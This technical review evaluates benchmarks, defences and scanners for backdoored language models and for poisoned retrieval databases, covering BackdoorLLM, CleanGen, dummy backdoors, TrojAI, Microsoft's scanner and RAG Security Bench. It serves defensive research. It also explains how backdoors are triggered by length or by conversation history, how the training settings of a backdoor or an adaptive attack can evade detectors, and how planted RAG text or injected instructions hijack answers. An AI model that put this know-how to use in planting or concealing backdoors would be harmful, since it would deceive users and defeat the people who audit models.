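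In classification tasks, the rate without the trigger also depends on the number of labels. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks, 18 datasets and 12 models. Its BadNets attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 51.5% on film reviews with two possible labels, 27.4% on news stories with four, and 7.9% on encyclopedia entries with 14. If the labels are equally common, a model that ignored the trigger and answered correctly would have ASRs of 50%, 25% and 7.1%. The attack therefore seems to have had almost no effect on any of the three tasks, although 51.5% looks like a partial success.

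Unlike BackdoorLLM, ELBA-Bench reports accuracy on clean inputs and how much a trigger changes a text's meaning and fluency, which indicates how easily someone might notice the trigger. It also reports a false trigger rate, the share of inputs with a false trigger that still produce the attacker's label. On a dataset of tweets, two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat both had an ASR of 100%, but one had a false trigger rate of 99% and the other 10.5%. A defender is more likely to find a backdoor by accident if it responds to the wrong trigger. After a repair, a tester should also try variations on the trigger, since the model might still respond to them even if it no longer responds to the exact wording.

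ELBA-Bench leaves out poisoned pretraining because Liu and colleagues considered it impractical for most attackers. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues make that choice harder to justify. ELBA-Bench also compares attacks rather than defences, so it can't show whether any repair works.

### How the defences in BackdoorLLM work

BackdoorLLM tests its seven defences only against the five poisoned-data attacks, and only for forced refusal and jailbreaking. Li and colleagues explain that they found no public code for defences against the other attack routes. One defence uses GPT-4 to check whether a prompt contains a trigger, and it struggled to detect the forced-refusal prompts. The other six change the model or how it generates text.

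Fine-tuning trains the model further on clean examples to try to overwrite the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. Li and colleagues trained on 100 ordinary instructions with good answers, making three passes through them.

Pruning sets some of the model's weights to zero. BackdoorLLM uses a method called Wanda, which prunes half of the weights, choosing those that are small and have little effect on ordinary text. Pruning is meant to remove backdoors, which may sit in parts of the network that the model seldom uses otherwise.

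Quantization stores each weight with less precision, in this case as one of 16 values. Developers normally use it to save memory, but the rounding might also disturb the small adjustments that a backdoor depends on.

Another defence changes the sampling temperature, on the assumption that the attacker's answer is sensitive to this setting.

CleanGen acts while the model is writing. It compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to a token with the probability from a second, reference model:

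$$s=\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(\text{token})}{p_{\text{reference}}(\text{token})}.$$

In BackdoorLLM, a token with a score of 20 or more counts as suspicious, and CleanGen replaces it with a token from the reference model. Suppose a user asks for a soup recipe, and the suspect model gives "Sorry" a 90% chance of being the first word, while the reference model gives it 0.1%. The score is 90% divided by 0.1%, or 900, so CleanGen replaces "Sorry". This works only if the reference model doesn't have the same backdoor, and running a second model takes extra computing time.

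CROW adds small disturbances to clean inputs and retrains the model to keep neighbouring layers consistent despite them. It relies on the idea that a trigger makes the model's internal state change abruptly from one layer to the next, whereas ordinary text produces smoother changes. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger.

### What the defences achieved

Li and colleagues tested the six methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows the ASR with the trigger, averaged over the five attacks. The no-defence figure for jailbreaking has been corrected, as explained below.

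| Defence | Forced refusal | Jailbreaking | Share of the trigger's added jailbreaking effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.09% | 84.24% | |
| Fine-tuning | 37.99% | 83.82% | 1% |
| Quantization | 81.50% | 83.03% | 2% |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% | −3% |
| Temperature change | 18.05% | 83.57% | 1% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% | 82% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% | −3% |

CleanGen and CROW almost eliminated the forced-refusal attack. Only CleanGen made a clear difference to the jailbreaking attack, and the small changes from the other methods could easily be due to chance.

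The preprint's table of defences gives a different no-defence figure for jailbreaking, an average of 96.14%. This appears to be a copying error, because the five numbers behind it (100.00, 95.45, 98.81, 87.50 and 98.94) are identical to those for sentiment misclassification in the preprint's table of attacks. The jailbreaking column in that table averages 84.24%. The preprint's text also supports the lower figure, because it states that some defences increased the ASR for jailbreaking. This is true with a baseline of 84.24%, but with a baseline of 96.14%, every defence reduced the ASR for every attack.

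The error makes weak defences look useful. Against a baseline of 96.14%, fine-tuning appears to reduce the ASR by 12 points and CROW by 11, but against a baseline of 84.24%, fine-tuning reduces it by less than half a point and CROW raises it slightly.

The last column of the table uses the ASR of the backdoored models without the trigger, which the preprint gives as 33.26%. For CleanGen, the calculation is

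$$\frac{84.24-42.22}{84.24-33.26}=\frac{42.02}{50.98}\approx82\%.$$

This assumes that the tables of attacks and defences describe the same models, tested in the same way. That is reasonable, because the no-defence figures for forced refusal match in both tables for all five attacks. The averages also contain smaller errors. The five rates without the trigger actually average 33.95%, which would raise CleanGen's share to 84%. The table of attacks gives an average of 92.09% for forced refusal, but its rows average 84.09%, which is the figure in the table of defences.

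The calculation also assumes that CleanGen leaves the ASR without the trigger unchanged, and Li and colleagues don't report that rate after any defence. If CleanGen had lowered it to 21.05%, the rate for the original model, the trigger's remaining effect would be about 21 points instead of 9. CleanGen would then have removed only 58% of the added effect, even though the model complied with fewer harmful requests overall. A benchmark therefore needs both rates before and after the defence, so that it can report

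$$1-\frac{E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}}.$$

Li and colleagues suggest that forced refusal is easier to remove because the model always gives the same kind of answer. Harmful answers vary with the request, so a defence has no single response to suppress. They also suggest that fine-tuning may weaken a model's safety training. Their 100 fine-tuning examples came from a general set of instructions, which would do little to teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

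### When a low attack rate means a broken model

BackdoorLLM uses perplexity to measure damage to the model, and a higher value indicates more damage. Pruning raised perplexity from about 7.7 to 11.9 in the forced-refusal tests, while the other defences left it almost unchanged.

However, this measure can't detect damage from the temperature change. Li and colleagues tried temperatures from 0 to 3 and chose 3 for forced refusal. At temperature $T$, a token with internal score $z_i$ has a probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$, so a token that is 100 times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 is only $100^{1/3}$, or about 4.6, times as likely at 3. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, the model will often pick an unsuitable one, and its answers will probably become incoherent.

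The attack's success rate may therefore have fallen to 18.05% largely because the model could no longer write a complete refusal. Yet perplexity is exactly the same with and without this defence for all five attacks. This is because the defence changes the sampling temperature, while perplexity depends on the probabilities that the model's unchanged weights produce.

The best temperature was 3 against forced-refusal attacks but 0.5 against jailbreaking. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure which temperature works best, or tell which of the two attacks to prepare for.

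A fairer test of utility would run the defended model on ordinary tasks with the same sampling settings as the attack test. Perplexity could still be useful as a quick check for damage to the weights.

### Two repair methods from 2026

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, propose planting a second backdoor and then removing it. The defender chooses the trigger for this dummy backdoor, and so can easily train the model to ignore it. This training is meant to disable the attacker's backdoor as well.

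The method relies on different backdoors using similar mechanisms inside the model. To check this, the researchers measured how a trigger changes the model's internal state. If $h_\ell(x)$ is the state at layer $\ell$ for prompt $x$, and $x+t$ is the same prompt with trigger $t$, they averaged

$$h_\ell(x+t)-h_\ell(x)$$

over 50 prompts. They then compared the directions of the changes caused by different triggers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, it was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types. All of these backdoors served the same purpose, jailbreaking, so part of the similarity may simply reflect similar answers.

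The main tests used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three types of trigger: a random string, a writing style and a sentence structure. The poisoned, dummy and removal datasets each had 200 examples. The table shows the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the attacker's trigger, when the defender received a model that already had a backdoor. Utility is the average score out of 10 that GPT-4o gave the model's answers on a general test of helpfulness.

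| Defence | Random string | Writing style | Sentence structure | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0 to 5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3 to 5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9 to 5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6 to 4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2 to 5.4 |

BEEAR searches for changes to the model's internal state that imitate a trigger, then trains the model to behave safely despite them. It reduced the random-string attack's success rate to 8.1%, but the model's utility score fell from 5.3 to 1.6, which left it of little use.

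The dummy method also trains the model to refuse harmful requests, but the dummy backdoor seems to contribute to its success, because fine-tuning on refusals without one was much less effective. For Llama-3.1, Iwahana and colleagues report an ASR of at most 1% without the trigger after the repair, so the trigger still added 7 points to the ASR for the writing style and at most 1 point for the others.

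They conclude that the repair didn't substantially reduce utility, but this is less convincing for Mistral-7B-Instruct, whose score fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 when they repaired a finished model.

The defence has two more serious limitations. First, the defender has to know what the attacker wants. A dummy backdoor that made a model insult its users didn't reliably remove a jailbreaking backdoor. Second, Iwahana and colleagues didn't test an adaptive attack, though they acknowledge that an attacker might design a backdoor whose internal changes differ from the dummy's.

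*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers a narrower case, in which the defender trusts the original model but not the LoRA adapter added to it. LoRA adapters, which developers often share, are small sets of extra weights that specialise a model for a task while leaving its original weights unchanged.

The method estimates a "refusal direction" at each layer by taking the average internal state for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. A backdoored adapter tends to shift this direction. LoRA-Patch corrects for the shift by changing the internal state $h$ in the last eight layers while the model runs:

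$$\hat h=h+1.1\,b+0.6\,o.$$

Here $b$ is the trusted model's refusal direction, and $o$ is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction that is perpendicular to $b$, both scaled to length 1. The repair needs no retraining, and the defender doesn't have to know the trigger.

Huo and colleagues trained adapters on maths problems and poisoned 5% of the data using the five data-poisoning attacks from BackdoorLLM. The repair method LoRA-Patch reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 76.8% to 39.0% on Llama-3-8B, from 73.7% to 40.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 78.2% to 50.1% on Mistral-7B. Accuracy on the maths problems fell by about 1 to 2 points. LoRA-Patch was less effective on all three models when the adapters were trained on common-sense questions, and on Mistral-7B it reduced the ASR only from 78.6% to 71.1%.

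Huo and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which an attacker who knows about the defence trains the adapter to preserve the original refusal direction. On Llama-3-8B, this lowered the defence's average relative reduction in attack success rate (ASR) from 55.6% to 21.5%. However, the attack requires control over how the adapter is trained.

The main results report the ASR only for inputs containing the trigger. LoRA-Patch pushes every input towards refusal, so it may make the model more cautious in general without specifically affecting the backdoor. The maths scores show that the model doesn't refuse sums, but harmless questions on sensitive subjects would be a better test of general caution. The choice of layers also matters, since patching the middle layers reduced both the ASR and accuracy on the maths problems to 0%.

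Both studies confirm that CROW does little against jailbreaking backdoors. In the tests by Huo and colleagues, the average ASR with CROW was between 71.7% and 78.6%. Poor tuning, a risk when researchers compare their new method with its rivals, is a less likely explanation here because two of the researchers who developed CROW also worked on BackdoorLLM and one of them worked on LoRA-Patch. Neither study included CleanGen in its main comparison, although it was the only defence that clearly worked against jailbreaking in BackdoorLLM. It is therefore unclear whether the new methods are better than the strongest older one.

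### Triggers that the benchmarks leave out

The poisoned-data attacks in BackdoorLLM all use words or phrases in a single user prompt as triggers. Iwahana and colleagues added writing styles and sentence structures, but those are also features of the prompt's text. Newer attacks activate under conditions that such tests are unlikely to meet.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) exploits positional encoding, which represents each token's position in the input, so that the input's length can serve as a trigger. A defence that looks for odd words will miss this trigger, and a benchmark of short requests may never reach the length needed to activate it.

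To test for a length trigger, a benchmark would need to pad the same requests to several lengths with harmless text. It would also need to run them on a clean model, because a long input might weaken refusals even without a backdoor. Subtracting the clean model's change in ASR from the suspect model's change would separate the backdoor's effect from the effect of length alone.

A trigger can also be in the model's own earlier answer. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the user first asks a harmless question that tends to make the model use a particular ordinary word, which is the trigger. Because that word is now in the conversation history, the backdoored model complies with a harmful request in the next turn, even though neither of the user's messages contains the trigger.

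The researchers trained each model on 1,000 conversations. At the lowest poison rate, 5%, only 50 of these contained both the trigger and a harmful answer. For each harmful request, they also included a matching conversation in which the word was missing and the model refused. Here are the results at that rate:

| Model | First question produced the trigger word | Complied after using the word | Complied after the same kind of question without using the word | Complied after an ordinary conversation |
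|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.0% | 93.8% | 11.1% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.5% | 100% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 22.0% | 100% | 17.3% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.5% | 83.8% | 0% | 0% |

The ASR in this study counts only conversations in which the trigger word appeared. For Gemma it was 100%, but the first question produced the word only 22% of the time, so the whole attack worked in about 22% of attempts. Zhang, Guan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to their test, for which they deliberately chose questions that sometimes failed to produce the word, so that they could see how the models behaved without it. They report that better questions can produce the word almost every time. Their ASR is therefore a reasonable estimate for a skilled attacker, but a benchmark should also report how often the word appears, because a defence could work by preventing the model from using it.

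They describe the backdoor as strictly dependent on the trigger word, but the results for Gemma cast doubt on that. When a question intended to elicit the word failed to do so, Gemma still complied with 17.3% of harmful requests, compared with 1% after an ordinary conversation. The subject of the question may have become a weak trigger too. A test that compared only the trigger word with ordinary conversations would have missed this.

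Four defences had little effect: removing words that make a prompt less fluent, translating the prompt into another language and back, checking how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and quantization. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed at or above 70% after each defence, across all models and poison rates. The first three defences are designed to find something suspicious in the user's text, so their failure is unsurprising. The main tests didn't include methods that retrain the model, such as CROW, or that compare its output with another model's, such as CleanGen.

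This attack needs a conversation of at least two turns, and the main experiments always put the harmful request directly after the answer containing the trigger word. Nobody yet knows whether the backdoor would still work after ten unrelated messages. To test this, a benchmark would have to keep the model's real answers in the history and vary the number of turns between the trigger and the request. It would also have to control for the number of turns, because Zhang, Guan and colleagues cite another attack that uses the turn number as the trigger.

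## Can a defender find a backdoor without knowing its trigger?

The researchers who tested those repairs knew the trigger, but a company that downloads a checkpoint doesn't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. A scanner has to detect whether the checkpoint has a backdoor and, if possible, recover the trigger so that the defender can test it. Detection doesn't repair the model, as *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) points out, but it lets the defender reject it.

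Scanning a checkpoint is harder than recognising a trigger when it arrives in a prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple classifier used a backdoored model's activations (the internal numbers the model computes for each input) to separate triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of over 99%. AUROC is the probability that a random triggered input gets a higher score than a random ordinary one. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, some of the components that control how much one word influences another concentrate on the trigger words. But this happens only when the trigger is in the input, so a defender who has only the checkpoint must first find candidate triggers or look for evidence that doesn't depend on them.

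### Searching inputs, reading weights and training a classifier

Trigger inversion is a search for text that behaves like a trigger. It is simplest for a model that sorts texts into a few categories. The defender takes ordinary inputs $x$, guesses the attacker's label $y_t$, and looks for a string $t$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=\text{average over }x\text{ of }\;\text{CE}\big(M(x\oplus t),\,y_t\big).$$

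Here $M$ is the model, $x\oplus t$ is the input with the string attached, and CE is cross-entropy, which is low when the model gives $y_t$ a high probability. The defender repeats the search for every label. If one short string pushes almost every input towards the same label, the defender suspects a backdoor. A model that writes free text has no short list of labels, so the defender must also guess what the attacker wants it to write.

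Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. Some methods use a meta-classifier, which learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by training on many examples of both. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested one that had won an earlier competition. They trained 100 small models, half of them backdoored. The meta-classifier learned from the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of the weights in each layer of these models.

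A defender can sometimes find the trigger from a model's weights alone. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) used the weights to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger. The two models tested were small by current standards. The method also failed to recover either of two triggers when the attacker trained the model to keep this score low.

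### TrojAI and its sealed test models

TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, was the largest effort to test such detectors. Participants submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models that the participants could not examine beforehand, so that teams could not adjust their detectors to fit the test set. NIST hosted a public leaderboard, and the programme released datasets for other researchers.

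According to Yan and colleagues, the organisers generated 420 language models covering nine combinations of task and model design. They used 197 different trigger phrases, poison rates from 1% to 10%, and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00004. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on 140 of the programme's models, which classified the sentiment of texts. Half of them were backdoored.

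| Detector | Method | Backdoored models caught | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | Trigger inversion, word by word | 81% | 4% |
| DBS | Trigger inversion, token by token | 69% | 17% |
| Meta-classifier | Weight statistics | 69% | 0% |

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude in the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, that trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew, though it needs a lot of computing power. Weight analysis was fast and did best on small models when the defender had a reference set of other models, but in large networks the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant.

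TrojAI began work on LLMs after Meta released the weights of LLaMA in 2023. Its final report calls LLMs an unsolved security problem, because they accept so many possible inputs and because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. According to the report, these properties make traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible.

Reese and colleagues also describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that nobody planted. An image classifier that has seen cows mainly on grass might rely on the grass to recognise them, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a trigger. If a detector flags such a model, it has found a real fault, but a benchmark that labels the model clean will count this as a false alarm.

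In 2024, Rando and colleagues ran a competition to find jailbreak backdoors in safety-trained models. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) list it in *ToxScreen* among the work that gave defenders a known clean model of the same family to compare against, which someone scanning a downloaded checkpoint may not have. They also note that the competition covered only backdoors for harmful behaviour.

### The effect of training intensity

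Sealing the test models stops participants from tuning a detector to them, but the models may still differ from those a real attacker would make. Yan and colleagues argue that benchmark builders choose training settings that produce a strong backdoor efficiently, whereas an attacker may accept a weaker backdoor or a longer training run if that helps avoid detection.

They tested this with RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on film reviews (SST-2) and on a hate-speech dataset (HSOL). The trigger was a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They trained each type of backdoor at three intensities:

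| Training | Poison rate | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the ASR reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them. In the most extreme case, changing the training intensity reduced the meta-classifier's detection rate on backdoored HSOL models from 100% to 0%.

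The detectors failed for different reasons. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the meta-classifier. It seems to have made the models respond only to the exact trigger, so DBS got no useful signal from strings that were nearly right. It also moved the weights much further from those of a clean model, so their statistics no longer resembled anything in the meta-classifier's training set. Conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO. In a case study of one backdoor, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 after conservative training, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so even a search that reached the right string would probably have rejected it.

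The meta-classifier was trained on models built with TrojAI's usual settings. The moderate models fall within the ranges of those settings, but the conservative and aggressive ones do not. Its score of 100% therefore showed that it could recognise new models made by a familiar recipe. A benchmark should withhold some of the recipes from participants as well as the models, and report the catch rate for each recipe separately, because an average can hide a failure on one recipe. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored TrojAI models, but almost none of the moderately trained ones on SST-2.

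These experiments used one small text-classification model, so the size of the effect may differ for LLMs. But every attacker who trains a model has to choose a learning rate, poison rate and length of training, and can change them without knowing anything about the detector.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that narrows the search for a trigger by extracting training data from the model. Language models memorise some of their training data, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced their poisoned examples more precisely than their clean ones.

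The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, then lets it continue in 510 different sampling configurations. Next, it looks for fragments that recur in the resulting texts and cuts them into candidate triggers. It scores each candidate $x$ by placing it before a few ordinary prompts and averaging

$$\gamma\,L_{\text{attention}}+\delta\,L_{\text{entropy}}+\zeta\,L_{\text{divergence}}.$$

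The first term measures how much the candidate influences the model's processing of the rest of the prompt. In a backdoored model, the trigger has little such influence, as if the model handled it separately. The second term measures the output's unpredictability, which falls when a trigger forces one particular answer. The third measures how likely the model still is to give its usual answer when the candidate is present. A real trigger should make all three terms low, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set their relative weights.

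Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. If one makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that might write insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

The test set had 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and 13 clean ones. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%) with no false alarms. In the other six, the trigger produced insecure code, and the scanner caught five. For one of those five, the string it recovered did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Clean models need the same code test, because some harmless strings might also change how securely a model writes code.

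The test included many models but few distinct backdoors. All 41 fixed-output models shared one trigger and one target sentence, and differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The six coding models shared another trigger. The results show that the scanner works across several model families, but provide little evidence about whether it would find other backdoors.

On the fixed-output task, Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared their scanner with the scanners BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, and ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in a prompt can create a temporary backdoor.

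| Model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

To three decimals, BAIT's figures are 0.428, 0.923 and 0.769. These match 3/7, 12/13 and 10/13, not fractions of 6 or 12, so each group seems to include one extra model. If the extra model was clean and BAIT wrongly flagged it, BAIT caught 12 of 12 Phi models and 10 of 12 Llama models, the same as Microsoft's scanner. The comparison is therefore less clear than it looks in the table.

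The scanner works partly because inexact triggers can also activate backdoors. Parts of a trigger often worked, and in the smallest model a single token from it activated the backdoor about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact triggers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss some other types of backdoor.

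The method also needs a trigger that a model can memorise and repeat. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to a certain subject discussed in a certain tone. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested just the scanner's first step, but the later steps can only work on what the first one finds.

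### Recovering triggers when the behaviour is known

ToxScreen, a benchmark by Hughes and colleagues, contains about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and a matched clean model for each configuration. The defender has a model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as compliance with harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

The most successful method was a simple look-up. The researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Gradient-based searches, which construct a string instead of choosing one from a list, found general jailbreaks but never the trigger.

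The look-up used a list that already contained the trigger, and the researchers inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared during training. A real defender has neither advantage. The result shows that a defender can recognise a trigger by its effect, but not that the defender can find it. The search also grows quickly with trigger length. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million answers, and testing every ordered pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

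Ranking first doesn't always mean much either. In one Qwen model trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates also produced the attacker's label. When the same base model had a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the real trigger ranked only 345th because many other strings worked better.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues calculated

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with candidate }c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt alone})},$$

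where $\sigma_1$ measures how strongly a small change in the input can alter the weights' effect on the behaviour, such as refusal. If a trigger bypasses the model's refusal mechanism, $\sigma_1$ should fall. Keeping only candidates with $\rho\le0.80$ removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all of the triggers. However, the description of the method sets the limit at 0.70. A benchmark should fix such a limit before anyone sees the results, because choosing it afterwards can make a detector look better than it is.

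Some of the "backdoored" models did not have a working backdoor. For attacks meant to make answers negative, the highest attack success rate (ASR) was 5% on the 7-billion-parameter model and 8% on the 70-billion-parameter model. A scanner that labels such a model clean has made only a minor error, so a benchmark should measure the ASR first and report results for failed backdoors separately.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover exactly. One ToxScreen backdoor triggered by one politician's name also responded to other politicians, with an ASR of up to 97%, so a defender might find the general subject but not the original name. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer what kind of situation triggers a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

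A public contest in 2026 gave some idea of how difficult the task is on a very large model. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three models with 671 billion parameters each. Entrants got the full weights, access to activations and a 7-billion-parameter model to practise on, as *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports an update from the firm, which said that about 15 people had found the practice backdoor, three had found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody had fully identified the backdoors in the other two. In *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, one entrant, Kruger (2026), claims to have solved all three, which conflicts with the firm's account. Entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, so they never had to decide whether to keep looking.

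### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that 1% of the models in a repository are backdoored, and that a scanner catches 95% of them but also flags 5% of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of its alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+495}\approx16\%.$$

On a benchmark in which half of the models are backdoored, 95% of the same scanner's alarms would be right. Catching every backdoored model in the repository would raise the share of correct alarms there only to 17%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 49% of alarms would be right, and at 0.1%, about 91%. The repository figures assume that 1% of its models are backdoored. If the true share were 0.1%, only about 2% of the original scanner's alarms would be right.

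With the error rates from the TrojAI models and the same 1% share, about 17% of PICCOLO's alarms would be right, and 4% of those from DBS. The meta-classifier raised no false alarms, but there were only 70 clean models in the test. If a scanner raises no false alarms on $n$ independent clean models, the highest false-alarm rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

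For 70 models, this upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 4%. For the 13 clean models in Microsoft's test, it is about 21%, and if the true rate were that high, only 4% of the scanner's alarms would be right. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Hundreds of versions of one base model would not be enough, since a scanner might behave differently on another model family.

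The clean models also have to be hard to distinguish from the backdoored ones. Each backdoored model needs a control trained from the same base, on the same ordinary data, with the same learning rate and number of steps. Otherwise a detector could score well just by recognising heavy fine-tuning. Other controls should be easy to jailbreak or have natural trojans, because scanners are likely to confuse these weaknesses with backdoors. Some should have harmless conditional behaviour, such as answering in a fixed format after a certain keyword. The benchmark's builders must also decide how to label fingerprints, which are secret responses that an owner trains into a model to prove where it came from. Fingerprints work much like backdoors but serve a legitimate purpose.

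Matched controls would also help judge recovered triggers. If a string works equally well on the clean control, it is probably a general jailbreak. The benchmark should therefore record whether a scanner recovered the planted trigger, another string that works only on the backdoored model, or a jailbreak that works on both.

For the yes-or-no decision, a benchmark should report the catch rate at false-alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%, with the uncertainty in each figure. AUROC alone isn't enough. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow bell curves of equal width, a scanner with an AUROC of 99% catches 95% of backdoored models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Those are the same rates as for the scanner whose alarms were right only 16% of the time.

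## How are defences against poisoned retrieval databases tested?

Even a model with clean weights can give wrong answers if an attacker plants text in the database it searches. In a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system, a program called the retriever turns the question and every stored text into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It then gives the model the $K$ texts whose vectors are closest to the question's. An attack therefore works only if the planted text reaches the model and changes its answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses one part of the planted text to get it retrieved and another to change the answer.

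Some tests cover only the first condition. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) proposes two defences that act on retrieval alone. Its experiments test whether an attacker can make irrelevant documents retrievable, and whether the retriever still finds at least one relevant document when there is no attack. These tests take little compute because they don't run an LLM, but they can't show whether the planted text would have changed an LLM's answer.

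### RAG Security Bench

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions. Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench, has 13 attacks, 7 defences and 15 datasets, and it defines three goals for an attacker. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the system to give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. In denial of service, the attacker wants it to refuse a chosen question. In trigger-based denial of service, the attacker wants it to refuse every question that contains a trigger, such as a company's name.

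For the first goal, let $Q$ be the set of target questions, $D$ the original database, $P$ the planted texts, and $E_K$ the $K$ texts that the retriever returns. The ASR is the share of questions that get the attacker's answer $a_q$:

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf 1\big[\text{LLM}(q,\;E_K(q,\,D\cup P))=a_q\big].$$

For denial of service, $a_q$ is "I don't know" for every question. For the trigger-based version, the average is over questions that contain the trigger.

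The attacker can add any text to the database but can't change the user's question or see inside the LLM. In a black-box attack, the attacker also has no access to the retriever. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the retriever's weights but not alter them.

| Goal | Attacks | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen false answer | PoisonedRAG and prompt injection (each black-box and white-box), AGGD, CorruptRAG-AS, CorruptRAG-AK | The question; for AGGD and the white-box versions, also the retriever |
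| Refusal of a chosen question | JamInject, JamOracle, JamOpt | The question |
| Refusal whenever a trigger appears | AgentPoison, BadRAG, Phantom | The retriever; for AgentPoison, also the database |

PoisonedRAG supplies false evidence, while prompt injection uses instructions that specify the model's answer. CorruptRAG is designed to make each planted text effective on its own. Its AS version fills in a template, and its AK version has an LLM rewrite the filled-in template as ordinary factual prose. AgentPoison originally targeted agents' memory.

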